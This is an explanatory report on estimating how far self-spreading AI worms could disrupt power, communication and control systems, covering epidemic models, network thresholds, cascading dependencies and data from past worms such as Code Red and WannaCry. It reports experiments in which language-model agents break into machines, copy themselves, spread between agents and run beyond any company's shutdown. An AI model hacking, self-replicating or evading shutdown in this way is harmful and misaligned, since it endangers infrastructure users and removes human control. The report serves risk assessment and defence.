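# Estimating how far self-spreading AI agents could disrupt connected infrastructure

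## What spreads, what fails, and what an estimate has to measure

Power grids, communication networks and the computers that operate industrial equipment depend on one another, so a fault in one can stop parts of the rest. The fault can start with a storm, a broken part, a human mistake or a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. In 2026 researchers built and tested worms in which an AI system decides how to enter each new machine. *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (eNCA, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic warned in October 2026 that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart gadgets. Estimating the disruption requires following it from the first infected computer to the last customer without service, with separate names for the steps in between.

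### Worms and AI worms

The engineering association IEEE separates worms from viruses by how they travel. A virus attaches itself to an existing program or file, while a worm runs as a complete program. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws the boundary differently and also counts early email worms that spread only when somebody opened an attachment. The difference matters when a forecast uses a count of past worms as its baseline. A host is any computer or device on a network that a worm could infect. The payload is the part of the worm that produces its final effect on the host, such as encrypting the files.

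An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result. An AI worm uses a language model to choose its steps for each new host. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one from a language model, a memory and a set of tools, and released it inside an isolated test network. They contrast it with WannaCry, the 2017 worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry could enter only through a fixed set of flaws, so repairing them stopped it, whereas an AI worm can try another way in when one fails. Guan and colleagues' worm also runs its language model on the machines it has infected, so no AI company can switch it off.

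Writers use the label "AI worm" loosely. Halstead and Righetti use "AI-enabled" in their title for worms whose code stays fixed after release; AI helps the attacker beforehand but plays no part in the spread. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI worm" for a self-copying agent that a person releases on purpose, and treats an agent that copies itself on its own initiative as a different threat. The dollar figures from Halstead and Righetti and the infection rates from Guan and colleagues therefore describe two different kinds of software.

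### Infection, lost service and failure elsewhere

A host is infected once the worm's code runs on it. A service is lost when something an infected host helped to provide, such as electricity or telephone calls, stops reaching its users. A failure passes to a second service when that service stops because it needed the first.

A count of infected computers can overstate or understate the loss of service. Halstead and Righetti describe Storm Worm, which gathered infected computers into a network for flooding websites with traffic but did not directly damage those computers. Counting its infected hosts would overstate the number of machines out of use. The Melissa worm of 1999 left the data on infected machines intact but generated so much traffic that networks shut down, and some people whose computers were not infected also lost service.

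NotPetya, a worm that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017 and that spread worldwide, is the best-documented case of losses passed on to others. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of its cost with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). That study estimated that eight directly infected firms outside Ukraine lost $1.8 billion, and that firms further down their supply chains, which the worm had not infected, lost $7.3 billion in revenue, about four fifths of the measured loss. The total may be too high, because rivals may have picked up some of the missing sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. The study is good evidence that indirect losses can exceed direct ones, but it is poor evidence of how a power grid would behave, because the losses spread through unfilled orders rather than through power lines or data cables.

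### Connections and dependency links

Network researchers represent a system as nodes (such as computers, substations or telephone exchanges) joined by links. The pattern of links is called the topology. In some networks most nodes have a similar number of links, while in others a few nodes, called hubs, have very many.

A worm spreads along connections, which are paths that software can travel, such as a data cable or a wireless channel. A dependency link exists when one node stops working if another fails. Two nodes can have either kind of link, both or neither. An office printer can pass a worm to a server that works without the printer, and a water pump depends on the substation that powers it even if the two never exchange data. The two kinds of link also need different protection. A firewall cuts connections but doesn't change dependency links, while a backup battery weakens a dependency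 link but doesn't slow a worm.

The literature on cascades uses slightly different terms. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) calls all links inside one network, including power lines, "connectivity links" and links between networks "dependency links". Worms don't travel along power lines, so a map of an outbreak and a map of the grid can show the same sites with quite different links.

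A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure helps cause the next. Valdez and colleagues distinguish several mechanisms. A failed node may overload others by shifting its load onto them, take down the nodes that directly depend on it, or leave its neighbours with too few working neighbours to keep running. They caution that physicists' models of these mechanisms show what kinds of behaviour are possible but do not precisely predict what a particular system will do.

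### Office computers and control systems

Control systems are the computers that operate physical equipment. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2023 guide to securing them, classes them as "operational technology" and contrasts them with ordinary information technology. Staff can usually reboot an office computer with little disruption, but rebooting a control computer may be unacceptable because the process it runs cannot pause. Operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Control equipment typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and some of it runs for more than 20. By then, the manufacturer may no longer supply fixes for security flaws.

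Some of these differences raise an estimate and others lower it. Slow repair leaves a known flaw open for longer. But control computers often run unusual or proprietary software, which a worm with a fixed set of attack methods may be unable to get into. This is less of a problem for a worm that adapts. Control systems were also once isolated from other networks, but NIST describes how companies have since connected them to business systems and remote access, so a worm that spreads among office computers may now be able to reach the equipment.

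A service may keep running even when its control system is infected. NIST's list of possible incidents includes "loss of view", in which operators can no longer see the state of the equipment, and "loss of control", in which they can no longer command it. The equipment may keep working in either case, because some field devices are programmed to act without instructions from the control centre. NIST also advises operators to design systems that can fall back from full automation to manual operation.

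### How a grid and its control system need each other

A power company typically runs its grid from a control centre, which exchanges data with distant substations by cable, radio or satellite. The substations need this network to receive commands, and the network's routers and towers need electricity from the grid. NIST describes a hypothetical failure that involves no malicious software. A microwave link used to control power transmission fails, the operators can no longer monitor the grid, and a large generating unit goes offline. A transmission substation then loses power, and the resulting imbalance cuts power to a wide area and to the water treatment plants and pipelines that depend on the grid.

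Banerjee, Das and Sen (2017), in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks*, describe models that reduce the mutual dependence of power and communication networks to simple rules. In one model, a substation works only while it has paths to a generator and to a router that carries its commands, and a router works only while it has paths to a control centre and to a substation that powers it.

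A similar example, invented here, shows what such rules do. One power station feeds substation A, which feeds B, which feeds C. Server 1 controls B and gets its electricity from A. Server 2 controls A and C and gets its electricity from C. Data cables connect the two servers to each other and to eight office computers, making ten hosts in total. A substation works only while electricity reaches it and its control server works, and a server works only while the substation that feeds it works. Suppose a worm enters one office computer.

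1. The worm spreads to server 1, and its payload stops the server.
2. Substation B has lost its control server and stops.
3. Substation C received its electricity through B, so C stops.
4. Server 2 took its electricity from C. It stops, although the worm never infected it.
5. Substation A still receives electricity from the power station, but it has lost server 2, and it stops too.

The worm infected two of the ten hosts, and every substation went out of service. If it had infected all eight office computers and neither server, it would have reached 80% of the hosts without interrupting the electricity supply.

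Small changes to the dependency links alter the outcome just as much, even when the connections and infected hosts stay the same. If server 2 can also draw electricity from A, the cascade ends at step 3, with two substations lost and A still running. If B can run on its last settings without server 1, no customer loses power.

The example ignores how much electricity each part can supply. Banerjee and colleagues raise this objection to models that count any surviving connected cluster as working. They point out that the power stations left in a cluster may not generate enough for the equipment still attached to them.

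### Kinds of dependence

The standard classification of dependences between infrastructures comes from a 2001 article by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, excerpted in Penn State World Campus course material. A dependence is physical when one infrastructure needs a material output of another, as a coal-fired power station needs coal that arrives by rail. Server 2's dependence on substation C is physical. A dependence is one of information ("cyber" in the original) when an infrastructure needs data, as the substations need data from their control servers. Infrastructures are dependent by location when a single local event can damage several of them at once. In the article's example, damage to a bridge can cut both a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung beneath it, although neither needs the other. A fourth class, "logical", covers effects that run through human decisions, as when cheap petrol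 fills the roads with holiday traffic.

A worm usually reaches infrastructure through information links, and physical dependence can then spread the damage. It can also make systems in different places fail together, as if they shared a site. For example, two utilities that run the same software may both fail within the hour because the worm infected both. Counting the second failure as a cascade from the first would overstate the coupling between their networks, meaning how many nodes in one depend on the other, and how strongly.

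Petit and Lewis (2015), of Argonne National Laboratory, follow the 2001 article in using "interdependency" only for a relation that runs both ways and "dependency" for a one-way relation. In the invented grid, the failure passed from a server to the substations, back to a server and on to another substation. This could happen only because the servers and substations needed each other.

### The quantities an estimate has to cover

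Once somebody has released a worm, an estimate of the disruption needs six quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How much of the network the worm infects | Share of all hosts, or of vulnerable hosts |
| Speed | How fast the infection grows | Hours for the number of infected hosts to double |
| Service loss | How many infections stop a service | Share of infected hosts |
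| Spread of failure | How many other services stop as a result | Further services lost per service lost |
| Duration | How long the services stay down | Hours or days |
| Cost | What the outage costs users and owners | Money, or customers without service |

An example with invented figures shows how they combine. Suppose a region has 10,000 hosts and a worm infects 30% of them. If 2% of those 3,000 infections stop a service, 60 services fail. If each of those failures brings down another 0.5 services on average, the total is 90. With outages of 12 hours and a cost of $50,000 per service per hour, the loss is $54 million. Speed affects the loss through reach, because a faster worm infects more hosts before something stops it. An accidental kill switch in WannaCry's own code halted the attack after seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti.

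Now suppose the share of infections that stop a service could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The loss would then be between $5.4 million and $540 million, and a more exact figure for reach would barely narrow that range.

People often quote a figure for one quantity as if it covered the whole chain. Air and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, broke into a target machine and set up a working copy of another language model there in 81% of the attempts it did not refuse. The target had a single easy flaw and no defences. This success rate against one prepared machine could be an input to an estimate of reach, but it does not measure reach by itself.

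Guan and colleagues measured reach on a network they had deliberately stocked with common flaws. In seven days, their worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 hosts, or 61.8%. That percentage doesn't measure how many services would have stopped. The denominator for reach also needs checking, because they report that the worm gained control of 73.8% of the network, but their average of 23.1 hosts is 70% of 33. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm identified.

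Halstead and Righetti start earlier, with the chance that somebody releases a worm. They multiply the attackers' capability by their willingness and by the damages, so that a 20% chance of a $10 billion attack counts as an expected loss of $2 billion. A single figure for damages covers everything from reach to cost, and they base it largely on WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion). They exclude attacks that cause physical damage, including those on Ukraine's power grid, so their result cannot supply the missing figure for how failures spread between infrastructures. The cost figures for older worms are even less reliable. Halstead and Righetti note that at one congressional hearing in 2003, speakers and sources put the damage from the SoBig worm at anything from $500 million to $30 billion.

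## Choosing a model of how software spreads

Reach and speed, the first two quantities in an estimate, usually come from an epidemic model, a type of model first developed for disease. Each model divides a population into a few groups, such as susceptible and infected, and uses equations to describe how fast members move between them. The choice of model for a worm depends on whether anybody repairs infected hosts, whether a repaired host can be infected again, and which hosts can reach each other. Models that fit the first hours of an outbreak equally well can produce very different estimates of its final reach, such as a fifth of the hosts or all of them.

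### Spread without repair

The simplest model, called susceptible-infected or SI, has no repair. Suppose N hosts are vulnerable, of which I are infected and S are still susceptible. Infected hosts try others at random, so a share S/N of their attempts land on a host that the worm can still infect. The number of infected hosts grows at the rate

dI/dt = β I S / N

The infection rate β is the number of hosts that one infected host infects per hour while nearly all the others are susceptible. Early in the outbreak, the susceptible fraction S/N is close to 1, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/β. Growth slows later because more attempts land on hosts that already have the worm. The model always ends with all N hosts infected.

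Going from one infected host to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, since 2^13 is 8,192. That is 13 hours if the number doubles every hour and 13 days if it doubles every day. This assumes that most vulnerable hosts are still uninfected. If only 10,000 hosts are vulnerable, the worm reaches only half of them after 13 doubling times and needs about seven more to reach 99%. An error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in the number of vulnerable hosts, because a doubling time ten times as long makes the whole outbreak take ten times as long, while ten times as many hosts add just over three doublings.

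SI suits the first hours of a fast worm, before anyone has reacted. Units differ between papers, so it is worth checking them before borrowing a published infection rate. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) leaves out the division by N, so a rate of 0.8 in the equation above would be 0.0000008 in that paper's equation for a population of a million.

### Repair, immunity and reinfection

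Two other standard models add a repair rate γ, the share of infected hosts that staff clean per hour. A host then stays infected for 1/γ hours on average. In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, a repaired host is immune, and R counts the hosts that have recovered:

dS/dt = −β I S / N  
dI/dt = β I S / N − γ I  
dR/dt = γ I

In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, repaired hosts go back into S and can catch the worm again. The equation for I is the same.

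The reproduction number R0 is β/γ in both models, because one host infects β others per hour for 1/γ hours. An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. If some hosts are immune from the start, R0 multiplied by the susceptible share must be above 1, as Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) note in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*. An outbreak of a worm with an R0 of 2 therefore cannot grow if half the hosts already have the fix.

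In the SIR model the outbreak runs out of susceptible hosts to find before it has infected everybody. The final reach r satisfies

r = 1 − e^(−R0 r)

Over the whole outbreak, each host receives R0 × r infection attempts on average, and the exponential term is the chance of receiving none. With an R0 of 2 and a reach of 80%, each host receives an average of 1.6 attempts and has a 20% chance of escaping them all, which is consistent with 80% of hosts being infected. In the SIS model, the outbreak continues at a steady level where repairs balance new infections, with a share 1 − 1/R0 of the hosts infected at any moment.

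The rates below are invented. In every row, β − γ is 0.3 per hour, so the number of infected hosts initially doubles every 2.3 hours.

| Infection rate β (per hour) | Repair rate γ (per hour) | R0 | SIR: hosts ever infected | SIS: hosts infected at any moment, once steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 18% | 9% |

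The first few doublings are not enough to tell these outbreaks apart. An SI model fitted to the last outbreak would predict more than five times its true reach.

The last two columns also differ in that one counts all the hosts ever infected and the other counts the most infected at once. In the SIR model with an R0 of 2, 80% of hosts catch the worm at some point, but no more than 15% have it at the same time. At an R0 of 1.1, the peak is 0.4%. The peak is the relevant number if a service stops only while its host is infected, but the total is closer to the actual disruption if the payload destroys files that take weeks to restore.

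Zou and colleagues consider SIS a poor model of a single worm, because a host that someone has patched or cleaned will probably be immune to it. But they note that rebooting a computer removed Code Red, a 2001 worm, without closing the flaw, so the computer could be infected again. SIS suits networks where staff restart machines and fix them later, which could well happen with control systems that wait weeks for an outage. It may also suit AI worms better than older ones, because recovery is less permanent when a worm can try a second flaw after the first is closed. An estimate for such a worm should probably give results both with and without lasting immunity.

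Both models also have a constant repair rate, so a host infected for a week is no more likely to be repaired in the next hour than one infected a minute ago. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (2025) points out that real recovery times do not follow this pattern. Using a different distribution of repair times does not change the final reach in the SIR model for a given R0, but it can change the R0 inferred from a doubling time.

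### Reading a published reproduction number

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses the SIS model for an attack that copies itself from one AI agent to another, and its result depends heavily on an assumed repair rate. Each agent contacts five others per cycle, and in the most resistant case 40% of the attempts succeed, a rate taken from experiments. Operators are assumed to reset 5% of infected agents per cycle, and the infection settles at about 95% of all agents. If operators reset half of the infected agents per cycle instead, the same formula gives 37%.

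The paper also gives two reproduction numbers for that case. The first, 2.0, is the number of infections an agent causes in a single cycle (five contacts × 40%). The second, about 21, is the number it causes over the whole time it stays infected. Only the second belongs in 1 − 1/R0, and using the first would wrongly give 50%.

A worm with an R0 above 1 can still die out by chance, because a real outbreak may start from one host that somebody repairs before it infects another. *AgentWorm* says that any R0 above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, but that is true only of the equations, which treat the number of infected hosts as a continuous quantity. With a constant repair rate, a worm that starts on a single host dies out by chance with probability 1/R0, which is 50% at an R0 of 2 and 91% at 1.1. Early extinction is even more likely if a few hosts do most of the spreading, as *Share-Borne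 AI Virus* (2026) found in an experiment with AI agents. Chance matters much less once many hosts are infected. Zou and colleagues simulated a worm among a million hosts 100 times, starting from ten infected hosts, and the runs never differed by more than 0.23% of the population.

The average number of agents that each infected agent infects can change during an outbreak. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, it fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, and total infections grew roughly linearly. A figure measured in the middle of such an outbreak would understate R0.

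### When hosts can reach only some of the others

In the models so far, every host can reach every other. Chernikova and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable inside a subnet, a section of a local network where each machine can contact every address. It was also reasonable for Code Red, which picked internet addresses at random. It is wrong for an email worm, which spreads through address books, and for a company network whose firewalls block most paths between machines.

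For these cases, let b be the rate at which an infected host infects one particular neighbour. Some papers, including *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026), call the ratio b/γ the effective spreading rate. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), a fuller version of a 2003 conference paper, derived a threshold for this ratio that works for any pattern of two-way links. In their model an outbreak dies out if

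b/γ < 1/λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. The adjacency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every host, containing 1 where two hosts share a link and 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. To find it, write a 1 on every host, replace each number with the sum of the neighbours' numbers, and repeat. After many rounds the numbers grow by a steady average factor per round, and that factor is λ. If every host has exactly six links, λ is 6 and the threshold is one sixth. This is the point at which an infected host infects one other on average, so the rule agrees with R0 = 1.

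The answer is less obvious for a star network, such as one hub linked to 100 leaves that have no links to each other. After one round of the procedure, the hub holds 100 and each leaf still holds 1. After two rounds the hub and every leaf hold 100, and after four they all hold 10,000. The numbers grow by a factor of 100 every two rounds, or an average factor of 10 per round, so λ is 10 and the threshold is 0.1.

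The average node in this star has about two links, so a threshold calculated from the average would be near 0.5. Using that threshold, we would expect a worm with b/γ of 0.2 to die out. But it may persist, because 0.2 is above the eigenvalue threshold of 0.1, which accounts for leaves reinfecting the hub. At a b/γ of 0.1, an infected hub infects about ten leaves before its repair, and each of those has roughly a one in ten chance of infecting the hub again.

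The gap can be larger in real data. One email network that Chernikova and colleagues used has 265,214 addresses, which average fewer than three links each, but its largest eigenvalue is 103. The threshold is 0.36 when calculated from the average and about 0.01 when calculated from the eigenvalue.

An analyst without a full map of the network can still estimate the threshold cautiously. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that λ never exceeds the number of links at the best-connected node. If no host has more than 50 links, the threshold is therefore at least 1/50, or 0.02.

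### What the threshold does and does not settle

Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (2005), proved the same condition without Chakrabarti and colleagues' approximation that the infections of neighbouring nodes are independent. They also bounded how long an outbreak below the threshold lasts. For n hosts, the average duration is at most (ln n + 1)/(1 − λb/γ) times the average repair time. In the star with b/γ at 0.05, half the threshold, this limit is about 11 repair times.

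Their results above the threshold are weaker. On a large star, an outbreak with a ratio somewhat above 1/λ can still die out quickly if the worm does not infect the hub early, and a worm that starts on a few leaves may never reach it. *Epidemic threshold and localization of the SIS model on directed complex networks* (2025) describes 1/λ as a lower bound on the true threshold. A ratio below 1/λ is therefore reassuring, but exceeding it does not prove that an outbreak will last. The same paper notes that few studies cover networks with one-way links. This matters in practice because a control system may send data to an office network that cannot open a connection in return.

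Without immunity, an outbreak in the star persists because leaves reinfect the hub. If a repaired hub is immune, a worm with b/γ of 0.2 that starts on the hub infects about 17 leaves and then dies out. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2008) proves that, in the SIR case, an outbreak below the eigenvalue threshold stays small if few hosts are infected at the start. It also shows that outbreaks above the threshold become large on average only for some types of network. The threshold is therefore more useful for testing whether a network is safe than for calculating a worm's reach.

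### Networks with a few very large hubs

Many networks are heavy-tailed, meaning they have a few very large hubs. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), simulated the SIS model on artificial networks of this kind with up to 8.5 million nodes. Every node had at least three links, and the average was six. They found no threshold infection rate below which the infection always died out. It could persist at any rate, however low, if the network was large enough, because larger networks contain larger hubs.

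The share of nodes infected could still be tiny. The approximation derived for low spreading rates is 2e^(−1/(3x)), where x is b/γ. This gives 7% at a ratio of 0.1 and 0.25% at 0.05. In a network where every node had six links, the infection would die out at both ratios, since the threshold would be about 0.17. Hubs made the infection much harder to eliminate, but at these low rates they did not make it widespread.

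Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared this with records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Virus strains typically lasted between six and 14 months, although antivirus software against them was usually available within days or weeks, and even successful strains affected a very small share of computers. The model explains that pattern well. But Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also wrote that no virus in the wild had ever grown exponentially, and Code Red did a few months later. Their records covered viruses that travelled with files and email attachments, so they provide little evidence about a worm that contacts new hosts directly.

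Whether the threshold disappears also depends on the network's size and how its nodes are connected. Every finite network has a largest eigenvalue, λ, and therefore a threshold above zero. For an artificial heavy-tailed network with 3,000 nodes, Chakrabarti and colleagues calculated a λ of 11.5, which puts the threshold at 0.087. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* (2002), found that even large heavy-tailed networks can have a threshold when a node's neighbours also tend to be linked to each other, as they are on the internet. An estimate that describes a network only as "scale-free" therefore doesn't give enough information to tell whether a slow worm would survive there.

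### When the outbreak changes the rates

In all the models above, β and γ stay fixed while the worm spreads. Zou and colleagues argued that two things had changed during Code Red. People patched computers that the worm had not yet reached as well as those it had infected, and the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers, which slowed its search for new hosts. Their two-factor model adds both effects to SIR. With rates in the same units as before, it is

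dS/dt = −β(t) I S / N − dQ/dt  
dR/dt = γ I  
dQ/dt = μ S J / N  
β(t) = β₀ (1 − I/N)^η

Q is the number of hosts that people protected before the worm reached them, and J is the number of hosts infected so far, including those since repaired. In the third equation, people protect hosts faster as J rises, because more of them hear about the worm. In the fourth, the infection rate falls as infected hosts congest the network, and the exponent η sets the strength of this effect. The number of hosts still infected, I, is N − S − R − Q.

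The two-factor model fitted to Code Red uses β₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06 and η = 3. With these values, the infection rate drops by about half once a fifth of all hosts are infected. The initial R0 is 16, and at that value the ordinary SIR model would predict that the worm reaches practically every host. An earlier analysis with the SI model concluded that Code Red had infected almost all vulnerable online servers by 19:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. The two-factor model estimates that it had infected about 60% of them by then.

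Traditional models overestimate a worm's spread if everything else stays equal, because both of the factors Zou and colleagues add can only slow a worm. Their conclusion that traditional models will always overestimate the spread is too strong. An estimate can also be too low, for instance if a worm finds new ways in and the number of vulnerable hosts grows during the outbreak. The two-factor model suits a worm that is noisy enough to congest networks and slow enough for people to respond. A quiet worm might trigger neither effect. The model also cannot predict a stop written into the worm's own code, such as the one that halted Code Red at midnight UTC.

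### How a bad choice shows

The clearest way to test a model is to fit it to the first part of an outbreak and compare its forecast with the rest. The SI model matched the early hours of Code Red well but could not explain why the number of attempts to infect new hosts fell during the last five hours before midnight. For this test, a count of hosts still trying to infect others will show whether repair has overtaken spread, but a count of all hosts ever infected will not, because it can only rise.

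Chernikova and colleagues compared models on 15 WannaCry outbreaks that they recreated in an isolated network of 51 virtual machines. They scored each model on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The SIS curve was far from the observed one in every outbreak, and SIR was usually closer. A version of SIR with a dormant state, in which an infected host pauses before trying to spread the infection again, scored best in 14 of the 15 outbreaks. The pauses changed the timing of the spread but left R0 at β/γ.

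These fits rest on only five to ten infected machines per outbreak. For one version of the worm, the average estimates were 0.16 for the infection rate and 0.11 for the recovery rate, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. That implies an R0 near 1.5, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true value could be below 1. The models also assumed that every machine was vulnerable, yet the worm infected only 14% to 29% of the machines it contacted. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some may have been immune.

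They also proved that, in their model, a count of new infections is not enough to determine both the number of vulnerable hosts and the infection rate, because different pairs of values fit the same curve. A forecast of how far the software will spread therefore needs a separate count of vulnerable hosts, for example from a network inventory, even if the model fits the early growth well.

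## Calibrating on past worm outbreaks

An epidemic model needs an infection rate and a number of vulnerable hosts, and past outbreaks are the obvious source for both. The best record of the Morris worm is a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO (1989). *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured two later worms from their traffic. The figures for Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya come second-hand from Halstead and Righetti. Those for Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that travels in software packages, come from security firms and the trade press.

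| Outbreak | Infected | Vulnerable hosts | Doubling time (published; recalculated) | Path | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 hosts | Unknown share of 60,000 connected computers | None; thousands of hosts overnight | Research networks | Disconnection and patches, in two days |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 hosts | More than 359,000 | 37 minutes; 26 minutes | Random internet addresses | A stop date in its own code |
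| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 hosts | Slightly more than it infected | 8.5 seconds; 6 seconds | Random internet addresses | Too few hosts left to infect |
| Conficker, 2008 | About 10 million hosts | No figure | None | Directly between computers | No account |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 230,000 hosts | Up to 400 million, had nobody patched | 1.2 hours; 24 minutes | Internet and company networks | Kill switch |
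| NotPetya, 2017 | About 670,000 hosts | No figure | None | Inside company networks | Limits its authors chose |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025–26 | Hundreds of packages per wave | No figure | None | Shared software packages | Unclear; waves recurred |

Conficker helps only with reach, because Halstead and Righetti give neither its growth rate nor its ending.

### How researchers counted infections

Moore, Shannon and Brown counted the hosts infected with Code Red by watching a large block of mostly unused internet addresses, called a network telescope. Such a block receives little legitimate traffic. Each infected host tried about 11 random addresses per second, and the main block held one in 256 of all internet addresses, so a typical infected host would hit it every 23 seconds or so. They counted a host as infected once it had tried at least two addresses where no computer existed, and found 359,000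 infected hosts in less than 14 hours.

Counting infected machines by their addresses works for about a day. In the first half of August 2001, the network telescope recorded two million addresses spreading Code Red, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Internet providers often give a computer a new address when it reconnects, so a long count can include the same infected machine many times. Moore and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which many machines share one public address and are counted as one. Any count that adds up addresses over weeks or months needs to be checked for both errors.

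Slammer infections were harder to count because mistakes in the worm's code made each copy cycle through only part of the internet, so many infected hosts never contacted a telescope. The 74,856 addresses that Moore and colleagues recorded in 30 minutes are therefore a lower bound. They inferred from traffic that the worm infected over 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, which is their best-known finding. At its peak, Slammer made 55 million infection attempts per second, or as many every 78 seconds as there were internet addresses, so few vulnerable hosts could have escaped for long.

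Other counts rest on much less evidence. The figure of 6,000 infected machines for the Morris worm came from an estimate that it had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole internet, but GAO points out that other sites had different shares of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti start from one anonymous expert's estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine, which he based on what he had seen at several large companies. They divide that by Ukraine's reported 75% share of infections to get about 670,000 worldwide.

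The Shai-Hulud worm spreads on npm, a public registry of packages, which are bundles of code that programmers download and build into their own software. Reports on the worm mostly give the number of infected packages. For the November 2025 wave, CyberScoop reported almost 500, SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New 'Shai-Hulud' Supply Chain Attack* about 640, and Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) at least 700. These figures may differ partly because the outlets counted at different times.

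The choice of unit makes a larger difference. For the August 2026 wave, which researchers named ChainDrop, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* (2026) gives 868 packages in 1,381 versions, although its headline counts the versions as packages. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) counts 2,225 versions. The installs figure in Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) shows how popular the packages were, and most of those installs may not have involved an infected version. None of these figures is a count of infected computers, so none measures the worm's reach.

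### How fast the worms grew

The published doubling times for Code Red and Slammer are too long to use in an epidemic model. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated that each Slammer host at first infected seven others per minute (β), and converted this to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But 8.5 seconds (60/7) is the average time one host takes to infect another. Because newly infected hosts start infecting others immediately, the total doubles in 0.69/β, or about 6 seconds.

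The 37-minute doubling time given for Code Red also appears to be the reciprocal of the infection rate. The curve fitted in the Code Red study has an infection rate of 1.6 per hour, and 60/1.6 is 37.5 minutes. The doubling time at that rate is 26 minutes. An analyst who calculates the infection rate from a 37-minute doubling time would get a value about 30% too low.

Halstead and Righetti put WannaCry's doubling time at about 1.2 hours, but the seven hours before the kill switch contain fewer than six such doublings, or 57-fold growth. To reach 230,000 hosts at that rate, the worm would have needed about 4,000 infected hosts at the start. Growth from a single host would take nearly 18 doublings, or one every 24 minutes. The true doubling time depends on how many hosts the attackers infected at the outset, which nobody has established. This uncertainty affects the worst-case estimate. Halstead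 and Righetti extend the 1.2-hour rate and reach about 400 million hosts after 13 more hours, while a 24-minute rate would get there in a little over four. They consider their extrapolation too high, because growth slows as vulnerable hosts run out and defenders react.

For a worm that tries addresses at random, the infection rate is roughly each infected host's rate of attempts multiplied by the share of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses that belong to vulnerable hosts. Code Red's 11 attempts per second and 360,000 hosts give 3.3 infections per hour, about twice the fitted rate. Slammer's 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 hosts give 4.2 per minute, a little over half the fitted rate, possibly because the count missed many hosts.

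The rule is therefore accurate to within about a factor of two, and it accounts for most of the difference between the worms. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a longer article by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, explains that Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies, while only the capacity of each host's internet connection limited Slammer. Slammer's infection rate was about 260 times Code Red's, even though it had far fewer vulnerable hosts to find. The rule also means that one worm's doubling time can't be applied directly to another worm of this kind, because a worm with half as many vulnerable hosts takes twice as long to double.

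### Three paths and their limits

Random scanning comes closest to the models in which every host can reach every other. Its limit is the number of vulnerable hosts that accept traffic from the open internet, and Slammer came close to that limit. Code Red may also have infected machines that don't accept such traffic. In the telescope data, Moore, Shannon and Brown found 390 infected addresses of a type reserved for private networks, and they suspected that the worm had infected many more machines inside such networks without the telescope detecting them.

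Company networks have many internal connections but few links to one another, so a worm can quickly reach most machines in one network but may be unable to spread to others. Its total reach therefore depends on how many networks it enters and how large they are. Halstead and Righetti note that NotPetya spread only within networks, whereas WannaCry also spread between them. They cite reports that NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70% at the national post office, and that WannaCry infected 90% of the systems at the telecoms company Telefónica.

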